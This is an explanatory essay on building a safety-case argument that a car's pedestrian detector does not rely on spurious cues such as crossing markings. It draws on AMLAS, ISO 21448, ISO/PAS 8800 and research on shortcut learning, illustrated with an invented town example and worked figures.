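# Arguing that a perception model does not rely on spurious cues: the evidence in a safety case

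## Safety cases, perception models and spurious cues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers prepare safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and now also for cars that brake or steer on their own. In such a car, much of the argument concerns the perception model, the machine-learned component that finds pedestrians, vehicles and signs in data from cameras and other sensors. Developers train this model on labelled examples instead of writing rules for recognising a pedestrian, so it may learn to associate pedestrians with things that merely appeared alongside them in those examples, as well as with the look of a human body.

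A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the right answer in the data but may not do so in all the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Writers on machine learning also use "spurious" in competing senses. A model that depends on such a cue can perform well while the cue is present and fail when it is missing. The safety case must therefore give reasons to believe that the model does not depend on one.

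### What a perception model outputs

A single frame from a high-definition camera contains over six million numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An object detector, the most common kind of perception model for detecting road users, turns them into a short list. Each entry has a bounding box (the coordinates of a rectangle around the object), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that first draws the boxes and then classifies what is inside each. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an established family of detectors, does both in one pass. It divides the image into a grid, predicts boxes, scores and classes for each cell, and removes redundant boxes around the same object. The software ignores entries that score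 below a threshold set by the developers and passes the rest to the components that track objects and decide whether to brake.

A detector can miss an object that is there (a false negative) or report one that is not (a false positive), and either error can kill. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that the team built in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the camera model checks whether it is a pedestrian. If it is, the car brakes at full power. In their hazard analysis, the team rated a missed pedestrian as very severe, although the driver can still brake. They rated "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian, as somewhat less severe but almost impossible for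 the driver to counteract. A developer therefore cannot solve the problem of missed pedestrians simply by lowering the detection threshold, because that would cause more ghost braking.

The hazard from a perception error depends partly on its distance from the vehicle and how long it lasts. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that a false negative or false positive close to the vehicle may be hazardous, while the same error far away may be harmless. If a detector loses an obstacle for one frame, the car can make up for the momentary lack of braking by braking harder afterwards, but if the miss persists, it may no longer be able to compensate (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023, *STEAM & MoSAFE*). Borg and colleagues accordingly require that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.

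### A pedestrian detector for one town

Suppose a carmaker develops automatic emergency braking for use in one town (the example and its figures are invented). A camera behind the windscreen feeds a pedestrian detector, and the car brakes when the detector reports a person in its path. The carmaker gathered its training images mostly in the town centre, where marked crossings are common and people tend to use them. Of every 100 pedestrians in the images, 92 are on or beside the white stripes of a crossing. The images also contain many objects that a detector could mistake for a person, such as bollards, bins and posts, but only 20 of every 100 of these are at a crossing.

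The braking function will also operate on residential streets, where people step out between parked cars and there are no stripes. The carmaker needs to know whether the detector will find those people too.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case for this function would start from a broad claim and break it down into narrower claims that a test or an analysis can support. Three levels of the argument might read as follows.

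- The emergency braking function is acceptably safe on the town's streets.
- The detector finds pedestrians early and reliably enough for the car to brake in time, wherever the function operates.
- The detector does not rely on crossing markings.

The argument consists of the reasons that connect these levels. Hazard analysis shows that a missed pedestrian can lead to a death, so the claim about the whole function depends on the claim about detection. To detect pedestrians everywhere, the detector must, among other things, not rely on markings found only in some places. It relies on a cue if its output changes when someone changes the cue and leaves the pedestrian as he was. The carmaker places its evidence under the lowest claim, for instance the results of a test on unmarked streets. A critic can then challenge a specific claim or piece of evidence, perhaps by observing that the carmaker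 ran every test in dry weather. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standardised way of drawing such arguments. In a GSN diagram, a claim is a "goal", the reasoning that splits it into smaller claims is a "strategy", and an item of evidence is a "solution". Other symbols show the context, assumptions and justifications. The diagram branches downwards until each branch ends in a solution. This layout makes a weak step easier to find, though a tidy diagram can still contain a weak argument.

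Salay and colleagues, following the computer scientist John Rushby, want every step between claims to be deductive, so that the lower claims, if true, guarantee the higher one. Generalising from samples then happens only at the bottom of the argument, where evidence directly supports the lowest claims. The claim about crossing markings belongs there, because the carmaker has a finite collection of images and asserts something about every street on which the function will run.

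Those streets, with their weather, light and permitted speeds, make up the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the automated function is designed to operate. Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, prefer the definition in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, because it also includes the objects and events in those surroundings. Borg and colleagues deliberately limited SMIRK's ODD to rural single-lane roads with clear lane markings, clear daytime weather, a maximum of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The town function must handle a much wider range of conditions, such as marked and unmarked streets, rain, and dusk as well as day. The width of the ODD also affects which cues are spurious. If the carmaker restricted the function to marked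 crossings, almost every pedestrian it had to detect would appear with the stripes, so relying on them would do much less harm.

### Why training favours whatever predicts the label

Training starts from a set of n examples, each an image x with its correct label y, and searches for a function h that reproduces the labels. A loss function L measures how far each output is from its label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the average small:

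average loss = (1/n) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Legs, heads and road paint do not occur in this formula. Any feature that lowers the average is as good as any other.

The town example shows how strong the pull can be. With the commonly used logarithmic loss, the average loss is lowest when the model's score equals the share of pedestrians among training examples with the same features. Assume for simplicity that stripes are no more likely beside a clearly visible figure than beside an indistinct one. The odds for the best score are then the odds based on the figure's appearance alone, multiplied by a factor for the stripes. This factor is 0.92/0.20 = 4.6 at a crossing and 0.08/0.80 = 0.1 away from one.

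| What the camera sees | Odds of "pedestrian" from appearance alone | Best score at a crossing | Best score away from a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in full daylight | 1000 to 1 | above 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Person at dusk, half hidden | 1 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Bollard of roughly human shape | 1 to 3 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds the person in daylight everywhere. It finds the half-hidden person at the crossing but misses the same person in a residential street. The car also brakes for the bollard, but only at the crossing. These scores are the best possible ones for the images that the carmaker collected, so the errors are not a failure of training. The cue changes the result only in difficult cases, which is one reason it can go unnoticed. A street without stripes lacks them in every frame of the approach, so the detector would tend to keep missing the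 person until the figure became unmistakable. By then, the car would have used up part of its braking distance.

Real networks only approximate such ideal scores, and they can depend on a cue more heavily than the arithmetic requires. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of research on spurious cues, or "shortcuts", gives several explanations. Networks tend to learn whichever feature is easier, and broad white stripes are presumably easier to learn than people in every posture and kind of clothing. Networks also tend to favour the cue when the relevant features are noisier. Very large models may also memorise the few examples in which the cue is absent, here the eight pedestrians in a hundred who are away from a crossing, without learning from them what a pedestrian looks like in general.

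The survey separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling introduces. Its main example is a classifier of land birds and water birds. Water birds do appear more often against water, but a photographer's signature on every picture of a water bird is a product of how the images were collected. The town example combines both kinds of correlation, because people do tend to cross at crossings and the carmaker exaggerated that tendency by filming in the centre. Correcting the route would remove the exaggeration, but the tendency would remain in the data.

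### The husky and the wolf

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) contains the best-known demonstration of a shortcut, in which the researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked the 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

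To test whether people would notice the classifier's reliance on snow, the researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. The researchers then showed the same images with explanations from their own method, LIME, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. After seeing the explanations, 3 students said they trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

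The researchers introduced the snow cue deliberately, although later retellings sometimes present it as an accidental discovery. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often such faults arise in ordinary development. It does show that a model can be right most of the time for a bad reason, and that trained observers who look only at its answers can disagree about whether to trust it. The explanations helped with a cue that was large, visible and easy to name, and the two errors already pointed towards it.

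### The vocabulary of the standards

Three documents provide most of the terms carmakers use to argue about such faults. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out a University of York method with six stages, from scoping the safety case to deploying the model, and a reusable argument pattern for each stage. Paterson and colleagues restated the method in 2025, using a road-sign detector as the worked example. Borg and colleagues applied it to SMIRK, which led to 34 separate items of documentation and evidence even though the system's operational design domain (ODD) was tiny.

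ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the international standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, for example because an algorithm misperceives the surroundings. It complements ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, and explicitly covers the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms (ISO, 2022).

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification that adapts and extends both standards for AI components in production vehicles. Because uses of AI vary so widely, it offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project instead of detailed requirements that would by themselves make the risk acceptably low.

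ISO 21448 divides functional insufficiencies into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. For an object detector, Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a detection range poorly chosen for the ODD as an example of the first and a detection rate that is too low as an example of the second. An insufficiency can have no effect until a triggering condition activates it. The standard, as quoted by Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of the driving situation that starts a system response contributing to hazardous behaviour. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, the detector then misses an obstacle and the car does not brake, so it may hit the obstacle if it is in the car's path.

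In this scheme, the detector's reliance on crossing markings is a performance insufficiency. The triggering condition for a missed pedestrian is the absence of markings, together with whatever else makes the person hard to see, such as dusk or a parked car. The triggering condition for ghost braking is the presence of both markings and a bollard. There may also be an earlier insufficiency of specification, if nobody required the carmaker to collect images from unmarked streets.

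ISO 21448 also calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" if nobody has yet shown that it provokes a reaction. An unmarked street is one until testing shows that the detector does worse there because the stripes are missing. The carmaker can at least plan that test, because crossing markings are a named cue, meaning that the developers have identified it and can measure or vary it. The detector might also depend on dropped kerbs or the light under street lamps. If nobody has thought of these, they won't be on any list of potential triggering conditions.

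## What a claim of freedom from spurious cues asserts

Suppose the carmaker takes 1,000 test scenes in which its detector found a pedestrian at a crossing, edits out the stripes and runs the detector again. The average score falls by 0.01, and the detector now misses three of the 1,000 people. One engineer concludes that the detector does not rely on crossing markings to any extent that matters, while another thinks it plainly does. They agree about the result but interpret the claim differently, because "the detector does not rely on crossing markings" does not specify how large a change counts as reliance, in which scenes, or whether every such change is a fault. If the carmaker settles these points only after the test, it can interpret almost any result as support for the claim.

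### Four senses of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or a common cause rather than from one variable causing the other. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. The statistical definition also fits crossing markings badly. If the town paints a new crossing, people will start to use it, so part of the correlation between stripes and pedestrians is causal.

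Bell and Wang found four other grounds on which researchers object to a correlation, and many papers use more than one. The most common, appearing in 44% of the papers, is generalizability, which means that a model should use only correlations that also hold on unseen data. Crossing markings fail this test if the detector will encounter people on unmarked streets. Bell and Wang object that researchers seldom specify which unseen data they mean, and that no correlation holds in every conceivable setting. A safety case can meet this objection because its ODD specifies where the correlation has to hold.

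In 36% of the papers, relevance requires that a model use only features that bear on its task. Which features are relevant therefore depends on the task. Crosswalk stripes seem irrelevant to detecting a person because they are not part of one, but they can help predict what that person will do. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a network that predicts whether a pedestrian is about to cross, for which crosswalks and traffic lights were the two main factors. Bell and Wang criticize researchers for leaving "relevant" undefined and often assuming that the background of an image is irrelevant.

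In the harmfulness sense (28%), a correlation is objectionable if using it does harm, including when a model performs worse for some groups than for others. For the town detector, the harm would be that the car hits someone it failed to detect because they were away from a crossing. Residents of streets without crossings would bear most of that risk. To apply this sense, the carmaker must define the harms to avoid, and it can draw on its hazard analysis to do so.

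The verdict is less clear under human-likeness (18%). By that standard, a model should use the correlations a person would use. Human drivers look harder for pedestrians at crossings, but they don't overlook someone in plain view because the road has no stripes. Bell and Wang add that nobody has a complete account of human vision to compare a model against, and that developers often want a system to do better than people.

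"Relevance" has another meaning in AMLAS, where Hawkins and colleagues use it for how closely the data must match the domain in which the model will operate. One of their examples is a requirement that the camera position in every image be representative of the one on the vehicle, which excludes aerial views. The carmaker's images could all come from the right camera, at the right height, in the right town, and still show 92 of every 100 pedestrians at a crossing. They would be relevant in the AMLAS sense but would teach the detector to use a feature that is irrelevant in Bell and Wang's sense. An earlier paper, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), classes an inappropriate correlation between animals and image backgrounds as a failure of completeness.

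### Reliance as the effect of an intervention

All four senses concern whether a model ought to use a correlation, not whether it does. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the word "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The figure of 92 in 100 is therefore a reason to suspect that the detector relies on the stripes, but not proof.

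Proof would come from an intervention, a change to the cue and nothing else. For a scene s, with f as the detector's score for one particular object:

effect of the cue in scene s = f(s with the cue) − f(s without the cue)

A detector with the ideal scores calculated for the town would show an effect of about 0.01 for the person in full daylight. The effect would be 0.82 − 0.09 = 0.73 for the half-hidden person at dusk and nearly 0.6 for the bollard.

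The formula compares a scene with and without the cue, but real markings may also be worn, yellow or half covered by snow. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a definition that covers such variants. They write X(z) for the input as it would have been if a factor Z had taken the value z, with all else unchanged. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for practically every input and all values z and z′,

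f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Veitch and colleagues use texts, such as product reviews, as examples, but their definition does not depend on the kind of input. It is demanding because it applies to each input separately. They point out that a model can produce the same distribution of outputs under both values of Z without being invariant in this sense.

An invented set of 100 scenes shows the difference. In ten of them, removing the crossing's stripes lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.7 to 0.3, because the detector had treated the stripes as a sign of a pedestrian. In another ten, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.7, because pale trousers had blended into the white paint. The other 80 scores, all well above the threshold, do not change. The average effect is zero, and the detector misses ten people both before and after the change. But 20% of its decisions have changed, and it would miss ten of the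 people it found at a crossing if they were on a street without one.

The carmaker therefore needs both the average effect and the rate of changed detections, preferably with lost and gained detections counted separately. The rate alone is not enough because if every score fell from 0.95 to 0.55, no detection would change, but a little rain might then push many scores below the threshold. When Veitch and colleagues tested their own models, they reported how often the predicted label changed and the average size of the change in predicted probability, ignoring direction so that increases and decreases could not cancel out.

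### How correlation can mislead

An easier approach would be to compare the detector's miss rates at marked crossings and on unmarked streets in ordinary footage. This measures a correlation, which may differ from the effect of an intervention, even in sign. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) gives a small example. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. In the example, weather affects luminance (the light intensity of an object), and both affect how often a camera-based detector misses the object. The miss rates below follow from the paper's illustrative probabilities.

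| Luminance | Miss rate in images that happen to have this luminance | Miss rate if luminance is set to this level in all weathers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

When only the luminance changes and the weather stays the same, high luminance gives the worst result of the three (right-hand column). It has the best result in the middle column because 82.5% of the high-luminance images show sunny weather, compared with 60% of all images, and the detector performs better in sunshine at any luminance.

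Relying on the correlation would make the system less safe. Gansch and colleagues compare two ways of adjusting the brightness of camera images before they reach the detector. Adjusting towards high brightness, based on the correlation, raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while adjusting towards medium brightness, based on the intervention, lowers it to 5.39%.

Luminance is a triggering condition rather than a spurious cue, but the same mistake is possible with crossing markings. Suppose a detector ignores stripes and misses 1% of clearly visible people and 11% of half-hidden ones. If 10% of the people at crossings are half hidden, it misses 2% of them. On residential streets with parked cars, where half the people might be half hidden, it misses 6%. The threefold difference suggests that the detector relies on stripes, although it ignores them. Other differences between the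 two kinds of street could just as easily hide real reliance.

### Whether a detector may use context

Even if an intervention reveals reliance on the stripes, that reliance may not be a fault. People are more common at crossings, and a detector with an unclear image might reasonably take that into account. The literature review *Context in object detection* (2025) describes how the surroundings help to identify a partly hidden object, as the rest of a car helps to identify a wheel, and narrow the search to places where an object is likely to be.

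*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) argues that whether a feature is spurious or reliable can depend on the situation. A car that copies the speed of the car in the next lane may follow it through a red light. At a crossing, however, the other car may hide a pedestrian from view, and its braking may be the only evidence that the pedestrian is there, so ignoring it would be dangerous. The paper proposes a model that first predicts which features matter in the current context and then uses only those. It reports gains of about 5% over other methods in forecasting the motion of real vehicles. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) also defends using unstable features, which can carry information that stable ones lack, and presents a method for using them safely under certain conditions.

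Demanding strict invariance can also throw away useful information. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model ignores any part of the input that the factor influences, even if that part would help in every setting. In a street scene, that part could include the outline of a dark trouser leg against a white stripe. The stripe makes the leg easier to see. A detector could benefit from this without treating the stripe as a sign that someone is there, but not if its score had to stay the same with and without stripes.

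The argument from the neighbour's braking, though, is a better reason to slow the car than to relax the requirements on the detector. The hidden pedestrian is not in the image, so the detector has nothing to draw a box around. A carmaker could put a rule about crossings in the speed planner, where engineers can inspect it, and still require the detector to find visible people without using the crossing as a cue.

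*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) offers a way to decide which features a model must be allowed to use. The word "not" in a film review does not determine the verdict by itself, but readers need it to work out what the verdict is. Punctuation has no bearing on the verdict, so a model should ignore it. Crossing markings are like punctuation, because adding them to a scene or erasing them does not change whether a pedestrian is there.

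Using the cue also helps the detector find pedestrians at crossings while making it more likely to miss people elsewhere. Suppose the carmaker corrected its sampling and found that 60 of every 100 pedestrians in the town were at crossings, while the figure for bollards and similar objects was still 20 of every 100. The ideal score for the half-hidden person at dusk would then be 0.75 at a crossing and 0.33 away from one. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still miss that person on a residential street, even though its scores reflected the town's true frequencies. Fewer errors overall may not justify using the cue if the remaining errors affect the same people throughout the car's approach.

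Experiments suggest that current detectors can miss many more objects when the background changes. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, and pasted them onto other natural backgrounds. Five detectors missed between 90% and 227% more objects than in the original photographs, while their false positives fell. The detectors often proposed no box in the right place, so lowering the threshold recovered only some of the lost objects.

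The detectors did best when the object and background occurred together about as often as expected by chance, and worse when the pairing was very unusual or very typical. The same pattern appeared in unedited photographs, where the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical settings than in the middle group, and 8% to 23% more in the most typical ones. This second result is only a correlation, since objects in typical settings may also be smaller or more crowded, but it gives little support to the idea that more familiar surroundings always improve detection.

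Zlotnikov and colleagues also retrained one of the detectors with about 11,000 additional images in which they had weakened the link between object and context by altering the background or by moving, turning or resizing an object. On ordinary photographs, the retrained versions missed 9% to 21% fewer objects, depending on the alteration, but they also reported 22% to 36% more objects in total. None of these photographs came from a driving dataset, so the size of the effect for pedestrians on roads is unknown. For a function that must work on unmarked streets, the case against letting the detector use crossing markings seems stronger than the case for it. The case against using an effect such as improved contrast is weaker, because that effect does not depend on where people usually walk.

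### Four claims and what would refute them

The claim a carmaker has to make depends on how much reliance on spurious cues, if any, it is willing to tolerate. The four versions below permit progressively more.

| Claim | Meaning for the town detector | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** No reliance on any spurious cue | No spurious cue, whether or not anyone has thought of it, affects a detection anywhere in the ODD | One scene in the ODD where changing any such cue changes a detection |
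| **B.** No reliance on the named cues | Crossing markings and the other cues on the carmaker's list affect no detection in the ODD | One scene in the ODD where changing a listed cue changes a detection |
| **C.** Reliance on named cues below a stated limit | For example, removing the markings loses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians otherwise found | Sound evidence that the rate is above the limit |
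| **D.** Any remaining reliance causes no unacceptable risk in the ODD | Missed pedestrians and ghost braking that result from reliance on any cue stay within the accepted risk | Evidence that reliance on some cue, listed or not, leads to more risk than the safety case accepts |

The table treats A and B as claims about detections, after the threshold is applied. They would almost certainly be false if they were about raw scores, because altering almost any part of an image shifts a neural network's score slightly. Even for detections, a single counterexample refutes either claim. B is easier to investigate than A because the list of cues is finite, but its value depends on what the list includes. If a carmaker left dropped kerbs off the list, discovering that its detector depended on them would not refute B.

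C needs more detail than the others before anyone can test it. The carmaker has to state the limit, how it counts changes, and which population of scenes it counts them over. A low overall rate may obscure a serious weakness. If one scene in 100 shows a half-hidden person at dusk, and the detector loses all of these people when the stripes disappear, the overall loss is only 1%. Separate limits for dusk, partial concealment and other difficult conditions would make this failure visible.

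If A is true, so are the other three, and B implies C for the same cues. But neither B nor C implies D, which covers even cues nobody has named. D also requires information from outside the detector, such as how often people cross unmarked streets at dusk, how far away they are when the detector stops detecting them, and whether the car can still stop.

The three people lost in the carmaker's test refute both A and B if the editing changed only the stripes. They do not settle C with a limit of 1 in 1,000, because three or more losses would still occur in about 8% of such tests if the true rate were exactly at that limit. For D, the circumstances matter more than the count. Losing three people for a single frame at 80 metres may pose no danger, but losing one person throughout the last 20 metres could refute the claim if such encounters are common in the town.

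## Evidence about the data under AMLAS

All four claims about the town detector concern the finished model, but reliance on crossing markings begins with the images the carmaker collects. The carmaker can therefore begin its case with evidence about the data. In AMLAS, this evidence comes from the third of six stages, in which developers define requirements for the data, generate datasets intended to meet those requirements, validate them, and arrange the documents from these steps in an argument.

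### Requirements for four properties

Data requirements follow from the safety requirements for the model. If the detector must find people in all the town's light conditions, the carmaker has to specify which of those conditions its images must show. Light is one of the "dimensions of variation" that developers identify in the operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to consider four properties of the data.

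| Property | What a requirement specifies | Possible requirement for the town detector |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the operating domain | The camera sits where it will sit on the production car |
| Completeness | How far the data must cover measurable dimensions of that domain | The images include daylight, dusk and street lighting |
| Accuracy | How correct the data and their labels must be | Each bounding box encloses the whole pedestrian |
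| Balance | How the samples must be distributed | Half of the image patches show a pedestrian |

Balance can involve more than the number of samples in each class, because a dataset with equal numbers of every class can still be biased in a feature that matters. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. Hospitals would use the model for women too, so the developers should have set an explicit requirement for gender.

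The accuracy of the labels can also affect spurious cues. In one medical study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. In the town, labellers might overlook half-hidden people more often on residential streets than at crossings, where they expect pedestrians. Each omission would turn a pedestrian without stripes into an example of "no pedestrian" and so strengthen the correlation between stripes and pedestrians.

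Developers must then explain in a justification report why data that meet these requirements would allow them to train a model that meets its safety requirements. The guidance suggests expert review and statistical analysis for this.

### Three datasets and their validation

The developers generate three separate datasets. They train and tune models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. They do not see the verification data until they consider a model ready for release. A developer who knew which images caused failures could train a model that handled those images but still failed on others of the same kind.

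Paterson and colleagues add that verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete, because the data should over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems. For the town, these might be people at dusk on unmarked streets. The 2021 guidance, however, requires all three datasets to satisfy the data requirements, so a carmaker that uses both texts should state which datasets each requirement covers.

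A log records how developers collected, processed and augmented the data. Augmentation adds examples derived from existing ones or produced by a substitute such as a simulator, and it can introduce a spurious cue. Hawkins and colleagues explain overfitting with the example of a model that learns to separate safe from hazardous situations. Hazardous situations are difficult to film, so the developers add simulated images, a higher proportion of which show hazards. The simulated images also contain visual artefacts. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the model may fit such noise too closely, but the artefacts are also a cue, because an image that contains them is more likely to show a hazard. Testing on a similar mixture of real and simulated images would not reveal whether the model relies on the artefacts, since they would predict the label there as well.

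The road-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues use as their worked example carries a similar risk. Their dataset has too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. If some classes of sign received more of these than others, the look of the synthetic rain would help predict the class.

During validation, the developers compare the finished datasets with the requirements and justify any discrepancy. Some gaps are unavoidable, since nobody can film a young child running in front of a fast car. One example in the guidance is close to the problem in the town. Hawkins and colleagues note that developers may have to justify using JAAD, an open dataset with detailed pedestrian labels, because it shows a limited range of crossing types, although it is clearly relevant to pedestrian detection. Adding more types of crossing would close that gap without changing the proportion of pedestrians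 who were at a crossing.

### The argument built on these documents

AMLAS provides an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation for this stage. Its three main claims are as follows.

- **G3.1:** The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
- **G3.2:** The data requirements are sufficient to ensure that it is possible to create a model that satisfies its safety requirements.
- **G3.3:** The data satisfy those requirements.

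G3.2 and G3.3 together support G3.1. The justification report supports G3.2, and the validation results support G3.3 separately for each property. Developers must also justify their choice of properties. The journal paper keeps this structure, although its diagram labels G3.2 and G3.3 as G2.2 and G2.3, apparently by mistake.

Hawkins and colleagues concede that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will satisfy its safety requirements. The journal paper keeps the cautious claim that the data requirements make a suitable model *possible*. In the full safety case, developers use the data argument as a reason for confidence in the claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements, but verification results have to support the claim itself.

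Because G3.2 uses the word "possible", it would be true of a dataset from which a safe detector could be trained, even if training on that dataset usually produced an unsafe one. A critic who suspects a spurious cue could therefore accept G3.2 as written and still deny that the data are sufficient.

### The 16,856 combinations

Coverage is hard enough to achieve even for a modest task. In an example by Hawkins and colleagues, a system sorts road signs into 43 classes under seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, from 0% to 70% of the sign hidden. Each combination forms a cell that should contain at least one image:

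43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 cells

Validation may show that some cells are empty, for instance the one for a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems. Developers should identify the gaps and explain why these gaps do not undermine the system's assurance.

Collecting images at random would fill the cells inefficiently. Even if every cell were equally likely, it would take about 174,000 images on average to get at least one for each. In reality, a rare sign in heavy snow late in the evening might not appear for years.

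The number of cells depends on which conditions developers list. For their detector, Paterson and colleagues list rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each. They require images of every viable combination, and there are up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728, though some may never occur. Their safety requirements concern stop signs, which normally stand at junctions. Because the list omits surroundings, the developers could fill every cell and still have a detector that used the junction as a cue.

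### When a correlation made a dataset incomplete

Earlier guidance from York defined completeness more broadly. *Sufficiency of training data*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, considers how samples are distributed across the input domain and whether suitable distributions and combinations of features are present. Like *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, it calls a dataset incomplete if animals and backgrounds are inappropriately correlated, and it cites the paper with the husky and wolf example.

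They also distinguish completeness from balance. Balance concerns the dataset by itself, such as the number of samples in each class, while completeness concerns how the dataset relates to the intended operational domain. By these definitions, the carmaker's images could be balanced and still incomplete because too many of the pedestrians are at crossings.

This definition is weak because Ashmore and colleagues give no test for whether a correlation is "inappropriate". A carmaker would have to set a limit based on what reliance on the cue could do in conditions where the cue is absent. Ruling out only correlations that are stronger in the data than in the operational domain would be too lenient, because data that matched the town's true frequencies would not prevent the misses on residential streets.

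The 2021 AMLAS guidance preserves this sense of completeness only indirectly, by referring readers to the earlier York page for additional advice on the data stage. AMLAS itself defines completeness in terms of how fully the data cover a set of measurable dimensions, and validation has to show that this coverage is sufficient. AMLAS marks required elements with the word "shall", and no "shall" sentence about completeness mentions correlation.

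The 2021 definition of balance is broader, because it covers the required distribution of samples in general. A carmaker could use it to limit the correlation between pedestrians and markings. But the carmaker could also report class balance and feature balance separately, as a note in the guidance suggests, and never examine how the two are related.

Paterson and colleagues instead define balance by the number of samples in each class, and completeness as the extent to which the identified features are present in the samples "for all classes". This definition of completeness rules out a dataset in which every pedestrian is at a marked crossing, if the developers have identified markings as a feature of concern. But a feature is present in a class if a single sample has it, so the definition does not limit how strongly the feature predicts the class.

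### Full coverage with a correlation of 0.9

Coverage may achieve little, as a hypothetical dataset shows. The carmaker cuts 10,000 small patches from its images, half with a pedestrian and half without, and records whether each patch contains crossing markings.

| | Crossing markings | No crossing markings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| No pedestrian | 250 | 4,750 | 5,000 |
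| **Total** | **5,000** | **5,000** | **10,000** |

If the images come from the right camera in the right town and all the labels are correct, the data are relevant and accurate. Every cell contains at least 250 patches, so the data are complete for both classes with respect to these two variables. They are balanced because half the patches show a pedestrian and half show markings.

Yet a rule that ignored the person and looked only for stripes would give the right answer for 9,500 of the 10,000 patches, or 95%. The correlation between the two variables is

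(4,750 × 4,750 − 250 × 250) / (5,000 × 5,000) = 0.9

on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. With such data, the presence of markings multiplies the odds of "pedestrian" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and their absence divides the odds by 19. For the half-hidden person at dusk, whose appearance alone gives even odds, the ideal score is 0.95 at a crossing and 0.05 away from one.

Training on the 250 pedestrians without markings and the 250 other objects with them does somewhat favour the human figure over the stripes as a cue. It may produce a detector that ignores the stripes, and G3.2 would then hold. But the stripes are useful whenever the figure is at all ambiguous, and the four properties, as the carmaker has applied them, do not prevent the detector from using the stripes.

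### Equal shares of the cue within each class

The carmaker could remove this correlation by adding a requirement such as the following:

> At each listed level of light and occlusion in the development data, the share of patches that contain crossing markings shall differ by no more than two percentage points between patches with and without pedestrians.

If markings appear in the same share of patches in both classes, they multiply the odds by one, so they carry no information about the label. That share could be 30% rather than half, although fewer patches would then show what people look like at crossings.

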